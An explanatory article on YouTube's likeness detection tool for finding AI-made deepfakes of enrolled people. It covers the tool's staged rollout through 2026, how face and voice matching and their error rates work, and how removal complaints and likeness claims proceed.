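# YouTube's Deepfake Detection Tool and Its Opening to the Public

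## What YouTube opened, to whom and when

Likeness detection is a tool on YouTube, Google's video platform, that searches newly uploaded videos for the faces of people who have signed up, in order to find AI-made imitations of them. If it finds a possible imitation, the person can watch the video and ask YouTube to take it down. On April 21, 2026, YouTube opened the tool to talent agencies, management companies and the celebrities they represent (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). In mid-May, the company announced a much larger expansion, to creators aged 18 or over.

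In April, YouTube opened the tool to people in show business, including film actors who had never posted a video. A schoolteacher who found her face in a pupil's fake had no assurance of access until the May step, and even then she had to use the tool through the settings of a YouTube channel. Summaries often merge the two steps and say that YouTube gave the tool to the general public in April. This gets the date wrong by about a month and, more importantly, misstates who the April step was for.

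### The basic terms

A deepfake is a realistic video, image or recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", the AI methods behind such fakes, with "fake". A person's likeness is their recognisable face or voice. The tool has searched only for faces for most of its history, so "likeness" in YouTube's announcements up to the summer of 2026 means a face in practice.

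YouTube compares the tool to Content ID, its older system for matching uploads against copyrighted music and video that rights holders supply. Likeness detection matches uploads against a person's face instead.

The YouTube Partner Program lets creators, YouTube's word for people who post videos, earn money from their channels. To join, a creator needs 1,000 followers and a set amount of viewing, as Engadget explained in *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*. Anyone who enrols in the detection tool supplies biometric data, which are measurements of the body that can identify a person. YouTube takes a short selfie video, derives from it a numerical description of the face called a likeness template, and compares new uploads against that template.

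### April: entertainers and the people who represent them

In April, YouTube named agencies, management companies and their celebrity clients as its audience. It credited Creative Artists Agency (CAA), United Talent Agency (UTA), WME and Untitled Management with helping to refine the tool. YouTube wrote that celebrities and entertainers were eligible "regardless of whether they have a YouTube channel". This was a change, because creators had until then enrolled through their channels, and many actors and athletes don't run one.

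The broader version of the story comes from an interview in which Google executives told The Hollywood Reporter, a film-industry trade paper, that anyone "at high risk of having their likeness abused" could use the tool. Tubefilter repeated the phrase in *YouTube cozies up to Hollywood by sharing its deepfake detector with studios*, with examples including journalists, politicians, musicians and athletes. It added that people who spot deepfakes of themselves on YouTube "can request access", with or without an active channel.

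Other outlets then dropped the word "high" from "high risk". The market-research firm EMARKETER, in *YouTube opens AI deepfake detection tool to brands, talent*, wrote that YouTube was allowing "anyone at risk of being impersonated" to sign up. Chakraborty, in *YouTube Expands AI Deepfake Detection Tools to Hollywood Celebs*, correctly reported the executives' words about high risk but wrote two paragraphs later that access was open to "everyone at risk". Nearly anybody with a photograph online runs some risk of impersonation, so a reader could fairly take these phrases to mean the public.

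The executives' remark and the written announcement can both be accurate. Most likely, entertainers became eligible as a class in April, while others could ask for access if they showed a serious risk. The May announcement also favours this narrow reading, since YouTube would have had little left to open if any adult who feared impersonation could already sign up. Social Media Today overstated the April change by calling it an expansion to "all actors, athletes, creators and musicians", because the May announcement was for creators outside the Partner Program.

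Some coverage also made smaller mistakes about who can use the tool. Tubefilter named Hollywood studios as recipients of the software, and EMARKETER listed brands among its possible users. YouTube mentioned neither, and enrolment requires a face and an identity document, which a company does not have. Agencies are also limited in what they can do for creators. YouTube generally wants a privacy complaint to come from the person it concerns, and PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, noted that an agency cannot file a removal request for a creator unless it is the creator's formal legal representative.

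### May: what "everyone" meant

YouTube announced the second opening in a post on its community forum. PetaPixel, in *YouTube Will Help You Find Videos Featuring Your AI Clone*, reported that the post appeared on a Friday, which was May 15. PPC Land reported it on May 16 as that day's news. Time zones may explain the difference, since a post from late Friday in California would be dated Saturday in Europe, and May 15 is the safer date to use. YouTube said it would switch the feature on channel by channel over the following weeks, so neither date marks when people could enrol.

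In the post, YouTube offered the tool to "all eligible creators who are over the age of 18". TechRadar took this to mean channel owners. But Jack Malon, a YouTube spokesman, told the technology news site The Verge that the company had no specific requirements for who counts as a creator. Engadget took his statement to mean that anybody can use the tool. Android Authority, in *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026), concluded that YouTube would treat virtually any eligible user as a creator.

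"Everyone" and "creators" are both defensible readings, because almost anyone may join but must do so through a YouTube channel. People set up the tool in YouTube Studio, the site for managing channels, and YouTube lets only a channel's owner or one of its managers do this. Someone who has never posted a video can therefore qualify, using either their own channel or one whose owner has added them as a manager. According to Malon, the channel needs no track record.

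The steps are the same for a YouTube star and a newcomer. On a computer, the person opens YouTube Studio, chooses "Content detection" and then "Likeness", and agrees to let YouTube use biometric technology to search for them. They scan a QR code with a phone, submit a government-issued identity document and record the selfie video. Verification can take up to five days. Several people who appear on one channel can each enrol, and YouTube advises them to use separate Google accounts. A shared account carries the name of the team member who first verified it for payments, so a colleague's identity document will not match and the check can fail. A channel's editors cannot set up the tool, but they can review what it finds for a colleague who has.

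Age is the firmest limit on enrolment. YouTube has used both "over 18" and "18 or older", including in the same forum post, but press reports consistently took eighteen-year-olds to be included. Younger people cannot enrol, though they have good reason to worry about fakes made by classmates. They can still use YouTube's ordinary privacy complaint, which is older than the tool and does not require enrolment. A guardian can file one on a child's behalf, but somebody has to find the video first.

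YouTube is vaguer about geographic limits, describing likeness detection as an experimental feature that "isn't available in some countries". *Likeness detection*, an explainer from November (Rijo, 2026), still listed both qualifications after the May rollout. In May, YouTube opened the tool to adults in the countries it covers who have a government identity document and a channel to enrol from.

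### The stages in order

The project became public in December 2024, when YouTube announced in *Partnering with Creative Artists Agency on the next generation of responsible AI* that some clients of CAA, which represents actors and athletes, would try an early version. YouTube planned to begin testing early the following year with award-winning performers and players from the NBA and NFL. TheWrap later gave December 2024 as the tool's first launch in *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection Access to Celebs, Talent Agencies*, but that is the date of the agreement, and testing came afterwards.

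YouTube then extended testing to creators, and on April 9, 2025 it named the first of them. They included the science presenter Mark Rober, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, the Brazilian mathematics channel Estude Matemática and MrBeast, who runs the most-subscribed channel on the site. Exactly when they started is unclear. Rijo points out that PPC Land's own articles have placed the start of the creator pilot in 2024 and also in February or March 2025, while the news site TechCrunch said only that it had run since earlier in 2025.

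YouTube first opened the tool on a large scale to creators in its Partner Program. It announced the expansion in September 2025 at Made on YouTube, its yearly product event, and gave the first wave of creators access on October 21. Search Engine Journal described that wave as the beginning of an expansion to every channel in the program over the next few months. MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18* put the number of eligible creators at 4 million. The headlines can be confusing because Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators*, about the September news, and Engadget's headline about the May opening eight months later both used the phrase "all creators". Axios made plain in its first sentence that it meant all creators in the Partner Program, a condition that YouTube removed in May.

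On March 10, 2026, YouTube opened the tool to what it called a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists, and promised in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* to expand access significantly over the coming months. Rijo notes that the company did not disclose the group's size or its members' countries. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reported a plan to extend access later to any official, candidate or journalist. The May announcement superseded that plan for most of them, since a reporter or town councillor with a channel could by then enrol on the same terms as anyone else.

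YouTube opened the tool to entertainers six weeks after the March pilot, and to other adults three and a half weeks after that, in May. It had chosen each earlier group for its fame, public role or earnings on the platform, but the May opening required none of these. In August, YouTube added another option for users who find a match, a likeness claim that can block a video from view.

Voice detection came last. In May, YouTube's removal form asked whether a video also copied the complainant's voice, but Engadget reported that the tool could not detect a likeness from voice alone. YouTube had said that it aimed to cover audio during 2026. On September 24, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reported that voice was being added as an extra layer to make matches more accurate. *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout) described that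 season's plans differently, saying that the tool would come to mobile devices first and cover voice later. The announcement of voice detection can therefore be dated to September, but the feature itself may have arrived later.

On December 4, 2026, Diab (2026) wrote in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that YouTube was starting to release a tool that day that scans the site for AI-made imitations of a participating artist's singing voice. Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, reported the release the same day, along with new limits on payments for AI-generated tracks. The singing tool is for artists and their representatives, much the same kind of audience that YouTube had admitted in April, whereas YouTube's May promise to adults in general was about their faces.

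## How the tool finds a face or a voice

YouTube needs a reliable record of what a person looks like before it can search for them. It gets this from the selfie video and identity document they submit during enrolment. After YouTube emails them to confirm that they are verified, its software starts checking new uploads for their face.

### From selfie to template

The identity document stops people from enrolling a face that isn't theirs. Without it, a stalker could submit pictures of an ex-partner and receive a running list of new videos showing the ex-partner. YouTube says it asks for the document and the selfie to prevent "fraudulent and abusive uses" of the tool. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Expands Likeness Detection To All Monetized Channels* reports that the person has to make specific movements while recording the selfie. Identity checks often require such movements to stop people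 from using a printed photograph of someone else.

YouTube makes the likeness template from the selfie and from images of the person's face in videos they have uploaded. Years of uploads show the face in lighting, at angles, and with haircuts or glasses that the selfie doesn't capture, so the template can better account for how much the face varies. A creator with 500 videos therefore probably gets a better template than a schoolteacher who opened a channel only to enrol, or an actor who has never posted a video.

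The consent lets YouTube process the audio of a person's own videos as well as their face, and YouTube may ask for a voice recording later. Stout reported that the planned mobile version will let people enrol and act on alerts about matches on their phones.

### One search of each new video

YouTube's software searches each video once, when it is new. Rijo points out that it does not go back over older videos. Someone who enrols in June after seeing a fake from May will have to look for any other fakes from May by hand. The tool therefore works best for people who enrol before they need it, which few people outside public life are likely to do.

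Because YouTube searches each upload only once, a fake that the software misses will stay off the person's review list even if the software later improves. But if someone uploads the same fake again, YouTube will search the new copy.

To find enrolled people in a video, the software has to pick out every face in it, including those of children and of adults who have never heard of the tool. YouTube says it immediately discards the data for any face that does not match an enrolled person. The remaining faces are possible matches, and some will come from genuine footage.

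### Why genuine clips turn up in the list

To find a deepfake of an enrolled person, YouTube has to determine whether the face is that person's and whether somebody altered the footage or made it with AI. Face matching helps only with the first. A clip from a real interview will match as well as a good fake, and often better, because it shows the person's real face.

YouTube's descriptions of the tool differ on whether it distinguishes AI-generated video from genuine footage. When YouTube admitted politicians and journalists in March 2026, it wrote that the tool looks for a participant's likeness "in AI-generated content", which implies that the tool detects both the person and the use of AI. YouTube's Help Center describes a search for videos that "potentially contain the face" of an enrolled creator, and warns that the review list may include genuine footage, such as short clips of a creator's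 own videos that other channels have posted.

If a news presenter's real interview appears on fifty other channels and another channel posts a fake of her selling a miracle cure, face matching alone would give her a list of 51 videos, 50 of them genuine. A reliable test for AI would cut the list to one. YouTube admits that the tool also lists genuine clips, so either it does not apply such a test to every match or the test is lenient or unreliable. Its public descriptions don't make clear which.

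These genuine clips are not false matches, since the enrolled person does appear in them. Removing them from the presenter's list would require better detection of AI, because better face recognition would still match them.

Detecting AI is the harder problem. Engineers usually train a separate program on large collections of real and fake videos to pick up traces of manipulation, such as flickering skin or a visible join around a pasted face. New video generators leave different traces, and ordinary filters and heavy compression can leave misleading ones. Somebody can also take a real speech and change only the mouth and the sound for ten seconds. Ordinary viewers are not much help as a check. A deepfake researcher writing in Fortune (2025) judged that they can no longer tell synthetic media from authentic recordings.

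YouTube may also have a good reason to make the AI test lenient. An enrolled person can recognise and dismiss a clip of their own interview in a few seconds, but they cannot act on a fake that the test has wrongly removed from the list. A lenient test adds almost no work for someone with little genuine footage online, but the presenter has to dismiss genuine clips every day.

When YouTube restricts a video over one of the likeness claims it introduced in August, the uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds, according to Rijo. Two of these are that the footage is not altered or made with AI, and that the claimed content does not appear in the video.

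### How software compares two faces

YouTube does not publish its matching method. What follows is the standard technique in face recognition, and YouTube's version may differ in its details.

The central component is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how engineers train one. They give the network pairs of photographs and adjust the numbers to raise the similarity score when both show the same person and lower it when they show different people. After enough pairs, the network produces similar descriptions of one person's face despite changes in lighting, angle and some ageing. It can also compare people who were not in the training pictures, so YouTube would not need to retrain it each time somebody enrolled.

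The description is a vector, which is simply an ordered list of numbers. Real systems commonly use several hundred numbers for a face. To compare two vectors, engineers often use cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction, a · b, multiplies each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other, then adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The fraction equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

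Suppose, for simplicity, that an enrolled person's template has only three numbers, (2, 1, 2), and a face in a new upload gives (2, 2, 1). The top of the fraction is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8. Each vector has a length of 3, because 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the square root of 9 is 3. The similarity is therefore 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89.

The software then needs a threshold, a score above which it treats two faces as the same person. The table compares five invented uploads with the template (2, 1, 2) and shows which would reach the review list under a strict and a lenient threshold if the software used face matching alone.

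| Face in the upload | Vector | Similarity | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear deepfake of the enrolled person | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 | listed | listed |
| Genuine clip of the enrolled person | (1, 2, 2) | 0.89 | listed | listed |
| Lookalike | (2, −1, 2) | 0.78 | not listed | listed |
| Blurred deepfake, seen from the side | (3, 0, 0) | 0.67 | not listed | listed |
| Stranger | (2, −2, 1) | 0.44 | not listed | not listed |

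The strict threshold excludes the lookalike but misses the blurred deepfake, while the lenient one catches both deepfakes but falsely matches the lookalike. No threshold gets all five right. The lookalike scores higher (0.78) than the blurred deepfake (0.67), so any threshold low enough to catch that deepfake also matches the lookalike. The clear deepfake and the genuine clip have the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

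A score of 0.89 does not mean that the software is 89% sure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that tests face recognition software from around the world, says in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that similarity scores cannot serve as probabilities and that each developer uses its own scale. An outsider therefore cannot compare a threshold of 0.80 in one product with a threshold of 0.80 in another.

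Operators usually choose a threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. NIST notes that some set it to limit how many cases go to human reviewers. On YouTube, the reviewers are the enrolled people and their staff, so the company's threshold determines how much unpaid checking they do. YouTube can reduce the trade-off by sorting the matches. It already marks some as higher priority, according to Search Engine Journal, so people can check those first and leave the doubtful ones for later.

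### False matches at YouTube's scale

A face recognition system that makes very few mistakes can still produce a lot of them on YouTube, because the number of comparisons is so large. For one enrolled person, the expected number of false matches is:

false matches per day = videos per day × faces per video × false-match rate

The false-match rate is the chance that the software wrongly accepts a stranger's face as the enrolled person's. If people uploaded 20 million videos a day with one face in each, an enrolled person would get 20 false matches a day, or about 7,300 a year, at a false-match rate of one in a million. At one in 100 million, they would get one every five days, or 73 a year.

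The difference matters most to people who are rarely deepfaked. Suppose one deepfake of a person appears each week. At the higher error rate, the tool lists it with 140 false matches, so fewer than one video in a hundred on the list is a deepfake. At the lower rate, there are about 1.4 false matches a week, and roughly two videos in five are deepfakes. Most people would keep checking the second list, but it is hard to imagine many schoolteachers keeping up with the first. Any genuine clips of the person would make that list even longer.

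The total number of false matches grows with enrolment, but these figures stay the same for each person because the software still compares every upload with their template. If a million people enrolled, a false-match rate of one in a million would produce 20 million false matches a day across YouTube, an average of one per upload. YouTube therefore had a strong reason to get this rate very low before it opened the tool to all adults.

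The real numbers will differ from the illustration in both directions. Many uploads, such as recordings of video games, may contain no faces, while footage of a football crowd contains hundreds. A video also contains many frames, and if YouTube requires a face to match in a large number of them, it can discard a false match with a stranger who resembles the enrolled person for half a second.

That will not help with a stranger who always resembles them. In practice, errors cluster around certain people, although the formula spreads them evenly over everyone who uploads. A person whose identical twin posts daily videos could get a false match every day, even if the software rarely confuses unrelated people. Someone with an unusual face and no relatives on YouTube might never see one.

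### Error rates in the NIST tests

The lower error rate in the illustration is realistic for good photographs. NIST tests face recognition software in two ways. In one test, the software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. In the other, it searches for one person in a large collection, which NIST calls a gallery. YouTube's task resembles the search, with the enrolled templates as the gallery and each face in a new video as the person to look up.

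Vendors report how often their software fails to match two photographs of the same person when its false-match rate is one in a million. ROC (2025), an American face recognition company, reports its NIST results at that rate. One in a million is therefore an ordinary setting for this kind of test, but it would give an enrolled person on YouTube 20 false matches a day.

Searches need far lower error rates per comparison. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) summarised results from July 2024, in which software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found. Its false-alarm rate was 0.001, meaning that one search in a thousand for somebody absent from the gallery returned a wrong person. Each search compares a face with everybody in the gallery. In a gallery of a million people, that rate equals roughly one error per billion comparisons,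 if errors are spread evenly. An enrolled person in the illustration would then see a false match about once every 50 days.

The best software has performed at about this level for some time. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) found that the most accurate programs missed close to 0.1% of people when they searched good portraits of 12 million individuals. Ageing, facial injuries and poor images accounted for much of the remaining error. Vendors have continued to improve since. In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest round of searches. It said it made more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photographs to border photographs.

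None of these figures comes from a test of YouTube's tool. NIST's portraits and visa photographs showed real people, mostly facing the camera in decent light. The face in a deepfake may be small, blurred, half-turned or slightly unlike the real person's. The Federation of American Scientists puts errors in NIST's tests at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions, but warns that accuracy is much lower on uncontrolled images such as surveillance footage. YouTube's miss rate on deepfakes is therefore likely to be well above 0.1%, but measuring it would require a test on deepfakes.

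Error rates also differ between groups. NIST measured this by having software search a gallery of about 350,000 people born in four regions. With one program, searches for East Asian women produced false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for East European women, and searches for West African women did so 19 times as often. With other software, the gap was no more than threefold.

NIST cautions that these gaps partly reflect the make-up of the gallery, because the software has more chances to pick a wrong person from a larger group. But the gallery had only 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, which cannot explain a 200-fold gap. It had fewer than half as many West African women as East European women, so the 19-fold figure understates the disadvantage for West African women. If most false alarms match people within the same group, adjusting for group size leaves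 a gap of about 60-fold for East Asian women and 50-fold for West African women.

A system normally applies the same threshold to everyone. If YouTube's software had a 60-fold gap between two groups, and faces from both were equally common in uploads, a woman in one group could get 12 false matches a day while a woman in the other got one every five days. It is not known whether YouTube's software has a gap anywhere near that size. The threefold result shows that a company can avoid the largest gaps by choosing or training its software well.

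False matches do less harm here than in policing, where the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face matches. Police officers have to judge a stranger's face, often from a poor picture. An enrolled person is looking for their own face and will usually spot a mistake at once. A false match only wastes their time, unless someone managing a long list for them acts on it without looking closely.

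### What a speaking voice adds

A face search cannot find every kind of imitation. If someone clones a politician's voice and plays it over a photograph of a building, the video has no face to match.

Voice matching works much like face matching. A neural network turns a stretch of speech into a vector, and the software compares that vector with one from a recording of the enrolled person. Preparing the sound is harder because people talking at once, with music underneath, are mixed into a single soundtrack, while faces in a picture usually occupy different places. The software has to separate the speakers before it can compare their voices. A cold or a cheap microphone can also change how a voice sounds.

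The voice detection that YouTube announced in September is a limited use of this technique. Stout and Macdonald both said it would make matches more accurate, which suggests that YouTube will use voice to check videos where it has already found a possible face match. Neither promised a search for voices alone, so the tool may still miss the cloned voice over a photograph of a building.

Even as a second check, voice could make the review list much shorter. Suppose face matching produces 20 false matches a day and a fairly crude voice check wrongly accepts one stranger in 100. If YouTube listed only videos that passed both, and the two checks' errors were unrelated, the 20 would fall to 0.2, or one every five days. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people who look alike are often of the same sex and similar in age, which makes their voices more alike, and siblings can sound alike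 too.

Requiring both a face match and a voice match would also hide some deepfakes. If each check caught 90 fakes in 100, and their misses were unrelated, only 81 would pass both. A deepfake that is silent or set to music has no voice to check, so it would not be listed at all. A better design would move a doubtful face match up the list if the voice also matched, but keep a strong face match even if the voice was missing. YouTube has not said how it will combine the two checks.

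Voice matching does not show whether a clip is genuine, either. In a real interview, the face and voice both match because they belong to the enrolled person, but a good clone may match just as well. YouTube still needs a separate test of whether someone made or altered the recording with AI.

### Imitations of singers

Singers need that separate test because a popular artist's real voice appears in an enormous number of uploads, from official videos to wedding films with a song in the background. A tool that listed them all would be useless. Diab describes YouTube's singing-voice tool as meant to find only AI-made imitations.

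Content ID in its usual form cannot recognise a voice, because it looks for copies of existing recordings. An AI-made track in the style of a famous singer may have a new melody and new words and imitate only the sound of the voice, so Content ID has no recording to match. To detect such a track, the software has to recognise the singer's voice in a song they never sang.

In an earlier announcement, *New tools to protect creators and artists*, YouTube said it had developed technology "within Content ID" to identify synthetic singing and planned a pilot for early the following year. It described its work on detecting faces as a separate project. The two have remained distinct, since Diab presents the singing tool as a new addition to the likeness detection that many artists already use for their faces.

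YouTube does not publish the method behind either the singing tool or the face tool. Content ID could plausibly help by recognising authentic recordings, which YouTube could then set aside before looking for imitations. That would still leave hard cases, such as a tribute singer who sounds very like the original without using AI, or a producer who uses AI to clean up an artist's real vocals.

When the tool finds an imitation, the artist or a representative can ask YouTube to remove it or can leave it up. Flynn reports that Diab modelled this choice on Content ID. Rights holders can earn money from videos that Content ID finds, but artists cannot yet earn anything from imitations of their voices. Diab told Flynn that control had to come first and "may lead to future opportunities".

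## What happens after a match

The news presenter with 51 videos on her review list still has to find the fake among 50 genuine interviews. She can filter the list by a video's views or a channel's subscribers to start with the clips likely to reach the most people. Once she opens a video, she can ask YouTube to remove it on privacy or copyright grounds, or archive it.

Archiving a video removes it from the user's list but leaves it on YouTube. The user can return to it and complain at any time, for example if a fake ignored at 200 views reaches two million.

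The copyright option is useful mainly against genuine footage. YouTube says it cannot remove real clips of this kind under its privacy rules, so the person has to rely on owning the footage. A creator who films herself usually owns the result, but the presenter's interviews probably belong to her broadcaster, which would have to file its own request. YouTube also asks people to consider fair use, the exception in US law that allows some copying without permission, before they file. A copyright request can have more serious consequences for the uploader than a privacy complaint. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, a valid request brings a copyright strike, a formal penalty against the account.

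Managers and editors of the presenter's channel can file for her, and YouTube treats them as authorised without further checks. By that rule, an agent she has made an editor could file too, although YouTube otherwise expects an agent to be a formal legal representative.

### The complaint and the uploader's reply

A removal request is an ordinary privacy complaint. YouTube quietly extended its privacy rules to AI-made imitations in June 2024, as Engadget's *New YouTube policy lets you request the removal of AI-generated content* reported the following month. Because this is a privacy matter, the person complaining does not have to prove that the imitation fooled anyone or that they lost money, and even a flattering imitation can qualify.

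YouTube normally accepts a complaint on someone else's behalf only from parents and guardians, legal representatives, close relatives of someone who has died, and people acting for someone who is vulnerable or has no internet access. It turns away spouses, siblings, co-workers and companies. The presenter's husband and her television station therefore cannot complain for her, but the assistant who edits her channel can if the presenter enrolled through that channel.

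The form is YouTube's *Submit a Privacy Complaint against AI-generated or other synthetic or altered content*. The presenter gives her legal name, the video's URL and the times at which she appears. She explains how someone altered or generated her appearance and describes herself well enough for a reviewer to pick her out. She can also link to evidence, such as the original broadcast. One form covers up to five videos, channels or comments. She must state in good faith that the content is synthetic and violates her privacy. YouTube may suspend the account of anyone who files a false claim. If the video came from her review list, YouTube fills in her name from the identity check and may show its reviewers a still from her selfie video.

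On the form, YouTube promises to notify the uploader and give them a chance to remove or edit the content, but in its privacy guidelines it says only that it may choose to do so. In 2024, the uploader had 48 hours to act before YouTube began its review (Tubefilter, 2024). The current guidelines give no fixed period, so YouTube can act at once on a dangerous fake, but the complainant no longer knows how long the uploader will have.

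During that time, the uploader can delete the video, or cut or blur the part that shows the person. Deleting the video closes the complaint, but making it private does not, because the uploader could make it public again. If the imitation is still there when the time runs out, YouTube reviews the complaint and emails the complainant the result. After removing a video, YouTube warns the uploader not to post another version with the same people, and says that it suspends accounts that violate people's privacy.

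### The six criteria

YouTube reviews a complaint about an imitation using the same six factors that appeared in *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos*, Music Business Worldwide's report on the original policy.

Some of YouTube's criteria are entry conditions. The content has to be altered or synthetic, the imitation should be realistic, and the person has to be "uniquely identifiable". A crude cartoon of the presenter would not be realistic enough. She would probably not be identifiable in a fake that shows her for half a second in a crowd, because YouTube asks whether other people could recognise her. A first name without any context would not usually identify her either.

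YouTube then considers whether viewers can see a notice that the video is synthetic, and whether the video contains parody, satire or other public interest value. It also considers whether the video shows a public figure in what it calls sensitive behaviour, such as committing a crime, taking part in violence, or endorsing a product or political candidate. YouTube doesn't say so, but sensitive behaviour almost certainly counts towards removal, since such scenes can do a public figure the most damage.

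The guidelines don't weight or rank the factors, and YouTube makes the final decision. If a satirist's video shows a senator taking a bribe, the satire is a reason to keep it up and the depicted crime is a reason to remove it, so neither the satirist nor the senator can predict the outcome from the guidelines.

The criterion on sensitive behaviour applies only to public figures, so it doesn't cover a schoolteacher in a pupil's fake, even if the fake shows her stealing. But the pupil would struggle to argue that the video is in the public interest. If YouTube rejects her complaint, she can still report the video for harassment.

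### Likeness claims

An uploader may first learn of the problem when YouTube emails them about a likeness claim. PPC Land (2026) described the rules for these claims, drawing on YouTube's help article and an announcement dated August 19, 2026. A claim can block a video completely, and a video that imitates several people can receive several claims. The uploader can leave the claim in place or dispute it, but cannot settle it by sharing advertising income with the person in the video.

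YouTube also applies likeness claims to private videos and to unlisted ones, which people can open only with the link. If an advertising agency uploads an unlisted draft with an AI-made version of an actor for its client to approve, the agency could receive a claim before the advertisement runs.

A claim does not result in a copyright strike or a strike under YouTube's general content rules. According to Social Media Today, YouTube says a valid claim "will not negatively impact your channel's overall standing, health, or features". This probably covers only a single claim, because YouTube still warns in its privacy guidelines that it may suspend accounts that violate people's privacy.

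It is less clear how a claim begins, but very probably a face match does not produce one until somebody asks for it. With Content ID, a match between an upload and a rights holder's file is enough; if likeness claims worked the same way, a face match alone could block a video. In the announcement that Social Media Today quoted, YouTube calls the new type of claim a "privacy-based AI likeness claim". PPC Land describes it as a complaint that the person or an authorised representative files, and reports that YouTube will tell uploaders who filed it. Stout wrote in October that removal still went through the usual privacy complaint process.

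The announcement, as both outlets reported it, leaves unclear whether YouTube has to accept the complaint before it restricts the video. The company's reference to a "valid claim" suggests that some check comes first. But uploaders can dispute a claim on the grounds that the person does not appear in the video, and a reviewer with a still of the person's face should rarely make that mistake. Most likely, a likeness claim is how an accepted complaint appears to the uploader, but YouTube could still block a video before any review.

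The new display also raises a privacy problem for complainants. On the complaint form, YouTube promises not to give the uploader a complainant's name without consent, but the video's details page will show who filed a likeness claim and whose likeness YouTube detected. These statements are hard to reconcile unless YouTube asks for consent first or shows only a representative's name. Being named would matter much more to a woman complaining about a former partner than to a famous presenter, since anyone could guess that the presenter had complained.

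### Four grounds of dispute

In the August announcement, YouTube added four categories for uploaders who think a likeness claim is wrong. YouTube described each briefly, so it is partly unclear what would count as proof. PPC Land notes that the company also gave no start date and no timetable for reviewing disputes.

Explicit consent means documented, verified permission to use the person's face or voice. A signed release that mentions AI would be the obvious proof. A contract for an ordinary filmed advertisement might not be enough, since an actor who agrees to be filmed has not necessarily agreed to let a computer generate new scenes.

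An uploader who claims parody, satire or public interest has to show that they used the likeness in a transformative way, for comedy, for criticism or in a newsworthy context. No document can prove this, so a reviewer has to watch the video and judge its purpose. How well this defense protects lawful speech therefore depends on the reviewer.

Uploaders can also argue that the content is not altered or made with AI. The original camera file or a link to the source broadcast would help. YouTube's category covers authentic, unedited recordings, so it may not cover a genuine interview that the uploader has only cut for length.

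The remaining ground, that the claimed content doesn't appear, applies to false matches. A man who looks like an enrolled actor could show that the face is his own, perhaps by pointing to his older videos.

An uploader who gets a privacy notice before any likeness claim has good reason to act on it, because cutting or blurring a few seconds at that stage may save the video. Once there is a claim, YouTube's documentation says only that the uploader can leave the claim in place or dispute it.

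### Why an AI label is not permission

An uploader cannot dispute a claim by pointing out that viewers knew the video was AI-made. YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* already requires uploaders to disclose realistic content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. The requirement covers face swaps and cloning someone else's voice for narration, but not beauty filters, obvious fantasy or a clone of the creator's own voice. YouTube may remove videos or suspend creators from the Partner Program if they persistently fail to disclose.

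YouTube made these labels easier to see in May 2026, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. The label for realistic AI content now appears directly below the player, or over the picture in Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. YouTube also began adding labels itself when its software detected significant photorealistic AI use and the creator had not said whether the video used AI. Creators can correct a mistaken label, but they cannot remove one if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools or if its C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, shows that it is wholly AI-generated. A label alone does not affect a video's recommendations or earnings.

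PPC Land reports that, under YouTube's help article on likeness claims, disclosing the use of AI does not give anyone permission to use another person's likeness. Labels are meant to inform viewers, and permission has to come from the person in the video. PPC Land compares this with a decision by Italy's data protection authority on deepfakes of the journalist Enrico Mentana, in which disclosure did not remedy the harm.

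A label can still help an uploader, because disclosure is one of the six criteria for a removal request. But an uploader who has labelled a video as AI-made can hardly dispute a claim by saying the video contains no AI. The remaining grounds for a dispute are consent, parody or public interest, and mistaken identity.

### Likeness claims beside Content ID claims

YouTube announced in August that it would put likeness claims and Content ID claims under one menu in YouTube Studio. Both types of claim can block a video, but they otherwise have little in common.

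| | Content ID claim | Likeness claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Usually an automatic match with a rights holder's file | A complaint from the person or a representative |
| Uploader's options | Leave it, remove the claimed part, share revenue in some cases, or dispute it | Leave it or dispute it |
| Money | The rights holder can run advertisements on the video and sometimes shares the income | No revenue sharing |
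| Penalties | No strike for the claim, but a baseless dispute can lead to a removal request and a strike | No strike, but repeated privacy violations can lead to suspension |

The biggest practical difference from Content ID, YouTube's copyright system, is that the deepfake tool does not let people earn money from other people's videos that use their face. Under Content ID, rights holders choose in advance whether to block matching videos, earn from them or just track their viewing figures. YouTube says that earning is the most common choice for music, and an uploader with a pop song in the background will often keep the video up and give away some or all of the income. Shorts of one to three minutes are an exception, because any active Content ID claim blocks them whatever the rights holder chose.

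Content ID also runs a "legacy scan," which YouTube's *What is a claim?* describes as a search for matching videos that people uploaded before the rights holder supplied the work. Likeness detection checks only new uploads.

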